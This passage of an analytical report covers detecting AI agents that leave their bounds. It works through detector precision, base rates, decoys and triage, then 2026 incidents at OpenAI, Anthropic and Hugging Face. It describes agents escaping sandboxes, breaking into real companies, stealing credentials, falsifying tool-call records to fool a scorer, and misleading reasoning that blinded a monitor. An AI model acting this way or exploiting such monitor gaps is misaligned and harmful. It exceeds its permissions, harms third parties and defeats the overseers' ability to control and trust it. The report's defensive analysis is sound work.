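The general detector has a much better AUROC, but the specific one is far more useful to a team that can review only 500 days. At that point, its precision is 8.6%, compared with 0.6% for the general detector. The general detector is more useful only when analysts review thousands of days. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 reviews would take 1,250 hours.

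Even the 8.6% figure depends on a fairly high base rate of theft. If only one day in a million contained a theft, a detector with the same error rates would produce about 8,500 false alarms for each true alarm.

The results are more encouraging when counted by case instead of by day. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues) describes two three-person plots planted in October 2012. The best detector ranked at least one day from each plot among the top 17 of about 150,000. An analyst could have reached both plots in around four hours and then looked for the other conspirators. However, the researchers identified the best detector only after they knew the correct answers.

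Over 16 months, the testers planted 54 cases based on 28 scenarios. Because the best detector kept changing, Goldberg and colleagues combined the scores of many detectors, without using information about which cases were planted. The combined score's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 by month and was usually close to that of the month's best detector. The combined score also generally beat the detectors designed for specific scenarios, although those often ranked a few matching days very highly. A company could reasonably use both kinds of detection, since a few good leads may be enough to uncover a case.

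Goldberg and colleagues treated all the original employee activity as harmless, so they would have counted any real thief their detectors found as a false alarm. They acknowledge that they could not measure the true false alarm rate.

The results also rely on software on employees' computers, which recorded copies to removable drives that a network monitor would have missed. In the 2013 study, the general detector did best when it compared each day with the same person's other days. That approach should work less well for an agent whose tasks change from one session to the next.

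### Decoy files and credentials

A canary is a decoy, such as a fake customer list or an unused password, that nobody needs for legitimate work. Opening the list or trying the password raises an alarm. The defender doesn't have to define normal traffic, because almost any use of the decoy is suspicious.

Suppose the AI provider with 10 million sessions a month and ten real attempts places decoys where its agents can reach them. If three of the attempts touch a decoy, and one in 10 million harmless sessions does so by accident, then three of the month's four alarms are real, a precision of 75%. The detection rate is only 30%, but staff can investigate every alarm thoroughly. These rates are invented, and the false positive rate is the least reliable of them.

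Backup programs and virus scanners open files that no employee uses, so the defender has to exclude these programs from its alerts. Agents are harder to exclude, because a coding agent may search every file in a project to find the source of an error, and it might open a decoy or try a password it finds there. If one harmless session in 10,000 triggered an alert this way, the provider would get 1,000 false alarms a month and precision would fall to 0.3%. A decoy outside the agent's assigned folders should cause fewer false alarms, but it will miss attempts that stay inside them.

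A decoy also protects only the place where it is stored. An agent that uploads the private log file it is already working on never touches a decoy, and neither does an intruder on an inference server who copies the weights directly. An alarm from a fake password may come only after the thief has taken the real files stored beside it. The alarm still gives staff a reason to change the real passwords, and if each machine has its own fake password, it also identifies which machine leaked.

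### Triage by people and by software

In Yang and colleagues' data, an automatic system blocked the addresses behind 45% of the later alarms without human review. Reviewing the remaining alarms, about 13,800 a day, at 15 minutes each would take 430 people working eight-hour shifts. The system also made many unnecessary blocks, since 39% of the alarms it handled were benign triggers.

People who triage alarms also make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own network and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but rarely justified their answers correctly.

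That accuracy would be too low for the AI provider's 10,009 monthly alarms, of which nine are real. If reviewers were right 83% of the time on both real and false alarms, they would dismiss one or two of the real attempts and escalate the rest along with 1,700 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.09% to only 0.4%. The study had only 12 participants, too few to establish a general error rate, but it is a reason not to treat an analyst's verdict as the correct answer when testing software.

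A language model could read far more alarms than a person could, along with the transcript and the user's instructions. This could help most with benign triggers, where the missing evidence is often context. The model would need permission to see that context, and it might read text planted by an attacker.

Two studies that predate today's language models offer little guidance on how well this would work. Only two of Alahmadi and colleagues' 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, and none of the 17 people interviewed for *Alert Alchemy* considered AI an important way to improve their work.

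Overall accuracy is as uninformative for automated triage as it is for detectors, because a program that dismissed every alarm would score almost 100%. A useful test must measure how many real attacks the model dismisses and how many harmless alarms it passes on. Live records alone contain too few attacks to measure the first reliably. Even a model that recognised all three attacks in Yang and colleagues' later alarms could have a true detection rate as low as 37%.

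A provider could get a better estimate by adding staged attempts to its normal review queue without telling reviewers which ones are staged. With 100 staged attempts a month, it could measure the detection rates of both human and automated triage to within about ten percentage points. The staged attempts would also make human reviewers more familiar with what an attempt looks like, since they would otherwise see only about nine attempts in every 10,000 alarms.

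## Counts of boundary crossings in AI developers' own logs

Alarm records from security operations centres mostly concern human attackers, so they can't supply a base rate for AI agents. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published counts from logs of their own agents. The counts come from unusual tasks, but they are a better guide than the invented base rates in the earlier examples.

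### Two reviews at Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six, a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

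All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In September, Anthropic reported a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts. The pool included training tasks, logs of agents that other agents had started, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the three incidents again, along with a fourth that Anthropic had discovered in August, and no others as severe.

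| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs or transcripts | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Flagged by the first stage | – | 9.2 million (1.9%) |
| Severe incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs in those incidents | 6 | 7 |
| Runs in severe incidents, as a share of the pool | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs in severe incidents, as a share of flagged transcripts | – | 1 in 1.3 million |

The second rate is about 2,900 times lower because Anthropic made the pool 3,400 times larger and found only one more run with an incident. The first rate is correct for cybersecurity tests with a possible route to the internet, and the second for a deliberately wide collection in which most transcripts had little chance of containing an incident.

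A detector's apparent precision depends heavily on the choice of pool. The earlier detector catches 90% of attempts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. One in 27 of its alarms would be real at the first pool's rate, and one in 76,000 at the second's. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 26,000 for the first pool and 1 in 76 million for the second.

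Chance adds further uncertainty. If the six runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first rate would be about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. They were not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What the counts include

Anthropic counted severe unauthorised access to outside systems, not exfiltration. The two categories overlap, because the models obtained credentials or user data from the organisations they broke into, which was exfiltration from the victims' side. But no model sent out Anthropic's own data, and Anthropic notes that the machines in the first three incidents had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The absence of such leaks is therefore weak evidence about an agent that works with customer records all day.

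The two kinds of event also produce different traffic at an egress monitor. An agent that breaks into an outside database sends out mostly small requests and receives the stolen data, while an agent that leaks its employer's files uploads them. A threshold on upload volume could catch the leak but miss the break-in.

The severity cut-off leaves out less severe crossings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate check of recent internal evaluations, which found that models had used various misconfigurations in their sandboxes (isolated test environments) without compromising any outside system. Counting those cases would raise the rate.

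The transcripts also vary widely in length. Each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the run that Anthropic examined most closely in the four-run incident contained more than 2,000 actions. A brief log from a helper agent also counts as one transcript in the pool of 481 million. A company whose agents work in long sessions should therefore expect more incidents per session than one whose agents answer short requests, even if both use the same model.

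### Cases that the reviews could have missed

For the first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts with possible internet access, but the agent missed a set of them. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A more accurate reviewer would not have caught it, because the reviewer never received those transcripts.

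The wider search largely avoided this problem by starting from almost everything, but its first stage would still exclude a transfer if the transcript contained no sign of internet access.

The second stage recognised all four known incidents. As with the four cases in Nadler and colleagues' test, recognising all four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%. If the rate was 50% and the pool contained four other severe incidents, the review would have had about a 6% chance of missing them all. Missed cases could therefore plausibly double the number of incidents, but they are unlikely to multiply it by ten. This reasoning fails for any kind of incident that the reviewer always misses.

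One of Anthropic's own tests makes such a blind spot plausible. Anthropic ran an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The review of 9.2 million transcripts also relied on Claude. It recognised the Mythos 5 incident, but it might have missed others in which the model's reasoning made a similar claim.

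### Rates when the task invites a crossing

An average over 481 million transcripts doesn't show how often a model crosses a boundary when it has both a reason and an opportunity. To measure that, Anthropic built simulated versions of the misconfigured exercise, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor ran the simulation, including the outside world. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

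Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The researchers also tested models on ordinary coding and data tasks that could be finished only by probing or breaking the sandbox. A third scenario copied parts of the OpenAI incident, in which models went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
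|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Each model's rate of boundary crossings varies by scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during the coding and data tasks, but it acted harmfully in a third of the security exercises. Training also affects the rate. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to cheat on tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did.

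These percentages are probably higher than the same models would produce in a fixed environment, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 likewise acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. All three were right that it was a simulation, so a model that would stop if it thought the target was real could score badly here and still be fairly safe in use.

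In another experiment, the researchers restarted the Opus 4.7 transcript during the model's attack on a real company. With the transcript unchanged, the model continued to engage with the company's system about 69% of the time. When the researchers added a banner to the system's output stating that access was not permitted, this fell to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A firmer note in the user's message reduced engagement to zero.

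The overall base rate is the share of sessions that create the conditions for a crossing, multiplied by the share of those sessions in which the agent goes ahead. If one session in a million combined an impossible task with an open route to the internet, a model that goes ahead 82% of the time would cross a boundary in about one session in 1.2 million, and one that goes ahead 33% of the time would do so in about one in 3 million. Both rates would be 100 times higher if the conditions were 100 times more common, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how common they are in normal use. A company can partly measure this for its own agents by counting tasks that fail and checking which machines have open connections.

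### Attempts come in clusters

AISI's tests produced a much higher rate. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of them (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the task appeared to require going beyond the intended scope.

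Even within those 122 runs, the rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 10 runs contained 19 separate actions, but AISI says these clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. One agent also left public instructions and reusable accounts, which agents in later runs found and used. The usual formulas for independent events don't apply when one attempt makes the next more likely.

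Anthropic's incidents were clustered for a simpler reason. Agents given the same faulty task tend to make the same mistake. All seven runs used evaluations from the same outside partner, and in all four runs of one exercise, the agent mistook the same real company for the fictional target.

Clustering makes a monthly average misleading. If there were one attempt per 69 million sessions, a provider with 10 million sessions a month would see one about every seven months. If attempts came in groups of four, it would see a group about every 27 months. In the months between groups, every alarm would be false, however good the detector was. A manager who judged the detector by its recent precision might turn it off before the next group of attempts.

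Clusters can also make discovery easier. If a detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each of four runs, it would have a 94% chance of catching at least one, and staff could then look for the others. The real gain is smaller, because a detector that misses one run of a task will often miss the others.

Knowing in advance where attempts are likely helps most. If Anthropic had applied the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate only to the 141,006 runs in its first review, it would have had about 141 false alarms and caught, on average, five or six of the six real cases. At 15 minutes per alarm, triage would have taken 37 hours. Applying the same detector to all 481 million transcripts would have produced 481,000 false alarms and taken 120,000 hours of triage, to find at most one more run.

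That comparison is too favourable to the narrow search, because the harmless runs in the first pool were mostly simulated attacks, which would probably cause far more false alarms than ordinary sessions. Anthropic has classifiers that block cyber misuse in its products, but it doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much. On the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, including many from before the model reached the internet. Checking whether the agent contacted an address outside the exercise would probably work better, since it doesn't require judging whether an attack is simulated.

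### Counts of data transfers and human misuse

The published figure closest to a base rate for exfiltration by agents comes from Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on that model, reports unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model responses), or fewer than one in 500,000. It reports circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01%, or fewer than one in 10,000.

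A session contains many completions, so the upper limit per session is higher than the limit per completion. If a session had 50 completions and every unauthorised transfer occurred in a different session, up to one session in 10,000 could contain a transfer. That is nearly 7,000 times the rate of severe incidents in the wider review. The two figures are compatible because the first is an upper limit on transfers of any severity, while the second counts only the worst cases of unauthorised access. Together they leave a very wide range for the base rate a company should assume.

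Other reports add cases without the totals needed to calculate a rate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes an OpenAI incident much like Anthropic's, involving the same evaluation partner and another real website that shared a fictional company's name, but doesn't give the number of runs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents selected cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people misused its models. These cases show that such misuse happens, but not what share of sessions involve it.

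A count of misuse also depends on how many requests an investigator examines together. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

The same post describes a large retrospective search for a different kind of misuse. For eleven months, Anthropic had mistakenly left its filters against biological weapons work off for traffic from outside contractors. The traffic comprised roughly 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. Excluding authorised tests, a classifier flagged 62 of the transcripts that Anthropic still held, and none of the 62 showed worrying misuse. That so few were flagged suggests that a model can search a large archive without overwhelming its reviewers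 if the target is narrow and distinctive, which exfiltration usually is not.

### Fifty trajectories a week

People can read only a tiny fraction of what agents produce. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that about 50 transcripts a week reach Anthropic's researchers for manual review, after automated monitors flag them and a second stage filters out false positives. At that pace, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider search flagged would take about 3,500 years.

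Reviewing fifty cases a week would still take two or three people working full-time if each case took two hours. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 12.5 hours, but 15 minutes is too short to judge a 20-hour run with 2,000 actions.

Limiting the queue to 2,600 transcripts a year requires very strict filtering. Suppose a developer's agents produce 481 million transcripts a year, or about 9.25 million a week. If a first stage flags 1.9% of them, about 177,000 a week go to a second stage, which can pass on only one in 3,500 and must do so without discarding the real cases. If severe incidents occurred at the rate in Anthropic's wider review, the year's queue would contain at most seven.

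Anthropic's monitors also skipped most of some kinds of traffic. The post lists sampling rates ranging from 100% for reasoning output from common agent software to 0.2% for other internal traffic with tool use and 0.02% for the remainder. According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents were in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The effect of that rate depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or single actions. If it samples runs, the chance of picking at least one of the seven was 1.4%. Sampling actions makes long attacks much easier to find. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack on the real company took about 150 actions, so the chance of sampling at least one was 26%. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about half of that model's actions during the attack, so the chance of sampling an action that it would flag was about 14%. A theft that takes a single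 upload has a 0.2% chance of being sampled either way, so each one that the monitor finds would represent about 500 that happened.

The sample misses some activity because Anthropic did not log it. The post describes an employee whose unlogged agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of the deletions because the jobs were missing.

Anthropic says it used to review most evaluations by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August 2026, it had extended offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Future counts may therefore rise because Anthropic detects more, even if its models behave better. They will also include attempts that the classifier stopped, which the two reviews of severe incidents left out.

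More coverage means more flags for people to review, and Anthropic has already had trouble reviewing flags on its training environments. During a pause that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, which should reduce such mistakes but will give reviewers more work. For agent traffic, moving from 0.2% to full coverage would multiply the number of flags by 500 at the same error rates, so the developer would need a much stricter second stage or many more reviewers.

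## Case reports from 2026 and the signals that exposed each incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. This case of agents taking data without permission is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers each published an account. OpenAI had several warnings in the weeks before the theft. The alarm that finally led its staff to the agents was triggered by unusual account activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not by the amount of data leaving.

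### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

The agents worked in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. Many could install software through a package service, an internal server that fetches software from outside and keeps copies. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training runs started leaving each other messages on this service in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it.

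| Date | Signal | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | Port sweep inside the research network | Security monitoring tool | Staff investigated and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Outage of the package service | Monitoring systems | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
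| 9 July | An agent's direct attempt to reach the internet | Outbound network controls | The controls blocked it, and OpenAI mentions no alarm |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Security monitoring tool | Staff stopped the tests |

In a port sweep, a machine tries many network ports to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep of 27 June to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't have to stop.

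The alarm and the diagnosis were both correct, but staff misjudged how serious the activity was, so a more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome. Models in ExploitGym have to find and use security flaws, so scanning is roughly what one would expect. SOC analysts similarly expect most of their alarms to have a harmless explanation. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alarms its staff had rightly closed before this one, which makes it hard to say whether the decision was careless or one that almost anyone would have made.

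By 5 July the evidence was much stronger. The agents had overloaded the package service, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the vendor. But incident response leaders still did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

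On 9 July, outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt at a direct connection, which is the closest thing in the case to an ordinary egress alarm. The agent then reached the outside network through the package service, as others had done the day before. Blocked connections may be a noisy signal, though, since agents often try to download things they cannot reach.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test. This criticism is fair for 8 to 19 July, but before then the tools did raise alarms, and people decided how to respond.

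### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

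Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating.

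Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses a language model to triage security alarms. The system flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals. This is a real example of weak signals adding up to strong evidence, although the company didn't say how many false alarms the system raises.

The correlation came late, however. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of the attack. According to a summary of it, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and nobody put them together in time. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came about 46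 hours later, after the security team had cut off network access. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face used language models to sort through the more than 17,000 recorded events the agents had left, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Any team that plans to use a hosted model for triage should check beforehand whether it will process logs containing attack commands.

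### The alarm of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual identity-related calls (requests involving accounts and permissions) from the package service's accounts. By then the agents had moved on from Hugging Face and were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

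The delay allowed agents to use stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm. Stopping the tests within two hours would have prevented this.

Staff did not yet connect the alarm with Hugging Face, although OpenAI had asked the company two days earlier, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI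 announced the next day that it was responsible.

Nearly eight days passed between the first command on a Hugging Face server and the alarm at OpenAI. No detector at either company linked the two, and people found the link only when they compared lists of stolen credentials.

### What a traffic monitor could have seen

The largest transfer for which OpenAI gives a size was a 731-megabyte private file that an agent downloaded through the package service on 12 July. An upload threshold would have missed it because it was a download. A download threshold might also have missed it, since package services are meant for fetching large files.

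Agents also copied a signing key out of OpenAI, from the package service to an outside site. OpenAI discovered this only during its investigation after the 19 July alarm. A signing key is a few kilobytes at most, so the transfer would look like any other small request in flow records.

Lists of suspicious destinations would not have helped much either. noze points out that the agents controlled the hacked machines entirely through reputable public services, some of them on Hugging Face's own platform.

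A narrower rule for the package service might have worked, because the service has a much more regular job than an agent and normally needs to contact only a limited set of software repositories. On 8 July, the first outside page that agents reached through it was an open-source project's bug tracker. An allowlist for the service would probably have blocked that connection, and an alarm about it would have been easy to interpret. OpenAI had restricted the agents directly but left a shared server with broader access than they had. The servers that make requests on agents' behalf may be the most useful place for a company to start monitoring its own agents.

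Network records were more useful after the attack. At Hugging Face, investigators used flow records to rule out a bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read. Byte counts can rule this out even when the content is unreadable, because a large database can't leave in a few small connections. The stolen content was harder to recover because the agents had encoded much of it. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually identified.

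### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began the first of its two log searches on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. In its four runs against the same real company, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic said in a later assessment that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Several hundred rows usually take up less than a few megabytes, so downloading all of them would barely change a byte count. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but none of the runs stopped for that reason.

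Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to access its database. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic, which learned of the incident from its own logs.

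In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real, but this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. This incident went unnoticed from January to August.

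The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, so a simple rule that raised an alarm on any connection to an outside address would probably have exposed all four incidents on the day they happened. It would have raised very few false alarms, provided the tests' own infrastructure was exempted. Nobody had set up such a rule because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that the two companies could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

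The victims did not reliably provide warnings. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations from its first search, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face did notice, but its intruders had run thousands of actions over several days.

### Testing the monitors on the same incidents

Both developers later checked whether their newer monitors would have caught these incidents. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The agents first regained internet access about three days before the breach, so the page might have come up to two days after they escaped. Staff could still have prevented the theft if they had stopped the tests when paged.

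OpenAI also tried its auto-review tool, which uses a second model to check risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks escape attempts as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber misuse filters in one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifier that supervises autonomous coding would have blocked two. The offline monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning without question would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, but it caught the others.

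These results are encouraging, but they include only detection rates. Neither company published a false positive rate for the same monitors at the same settings, and a monitor that paged staff about every cybersecurity test would also have warned them before the breach. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. If its live monitors benefited too, testing them on the same incident is a form of the data snooping that Arp and colleagues found in most of the papers they checked. Wijk and colleagues could not resolve this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

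The Hugging Face attack was also easier to detect because about 700 agents took part. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of catching each one would have had a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. The true figure would be lower because the agents shared techniques and their runs were far from independent. Even so, a monitor could detect this attack and still miss a single agent that uploads a single file.

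### When agents alter the record

A monitor that reads transcripts relies on them being accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined (about 7%) contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but the machine had run another. All the examples they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out larger, better-hidden ones. The agents' reasoning showed an intent to deceive the automated scorer, but the researchers found no sign of an intent to deceive people.

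OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the researchers, unless the monitors use a different record. A company that monitors its agents should keep an independent log of what each machine did, store it where the agents cannot reach it, and compare it with the transcript. Network records can be part of that log.

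The agents apparently did not try to falsify their reasoning, and wrote openly about what they planned to do. A monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence, but one that read only their actions could have been fooled. In the Mythos 5 incident, the actions were plain to see, but the monitor relied on the reasoning, which was misleading. It seems safer to judge actions and reasoning separately and investigate if either looks bad, although this will produce false alarms from both.

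Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided, to check this material over six days. That is at most about $300 per transcript, since they also analysed a database of 1.2 million entries from the message board. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their automated search for falsified tool calls missed some that they knew about from other evidence.

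### Incidents that stay out of the public record

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The list can't be used to estimate a base rate, because it has no count of sessions, or a detection rate, because it includes only detected incidents.

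The cases that become public are probably noisier than the rest. The agents at OpenAI scanned the network and crashed a server, and their victim published a report. An agent can post one confidential file to a permitted website without any of this happening. The published record would look much as it does now if monitors caught every noisy incident and missed all the quiet ones.

The known cases also share features that limit their relevance to a typical company. All the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents described here came from cybersecurity tests in which the developers had switched off safeguards and asked the models to attack something. Neither developer reports that an agent took model weights, so the cases provide no direct evidence about whether anyone would notice such a theft.

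The first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had described the targets in their reasoning as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. A count of incidents by cause would have changed between the two reports, although the logs were the same.

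### Changes since the incidents

OpenAI's August report describes changes to outbound traffic. Research machines may contact only a tightly controlled set of destinations, and high-risk tests may not reach the internet, even indirectly through a shared service. The remaining connections go through intrusion, exfiltration and volume detection. OpenAI gives no thresholds or error rates for any of these, so outsiders can't estimate how many attempts they would catch. OpenAI is also adding decoys and regular automated tests of whether the controls still work.

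Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cybersecurity tests without internet access unless a test needs it, and to verify this before each test. It also asked them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time, and to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents that face an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI's data support this. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

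The most specific change to triage is a time limit. OpenAI wants its reasoning monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects paged staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In August it was also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

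This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The alarm that day correctly reported a port sweep, so it was not strictly a false positive, but staff understood the cause and thought it tolerable. The new rule would have stopped the test only if staff had reserved "false positive" for incorrect alarms and not extended it to alarms with a familiar explanation.

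The rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare. If staff receive 20 false alerts a week and can clear 90% of them within 30 minutes, they will pause two harmless experiments a week. With 2,000 false alerts, they would pause 200 experiments, spend about 1,000 hours on urgent reviews, and be under strong pressure to clear alerts too quickly.

If both time limits hold, a pause should come within an hour of detection. On 19 July that would have been early enough to protect the 956 secrets. It would be too slow to protect a signing key, and whether it would protect weights depends on the connection. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send 450 gigabytes in an hour, more than a compressed copy of a one-terabyte model. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, the thief would have at most a thousandth of the uncompressed file.
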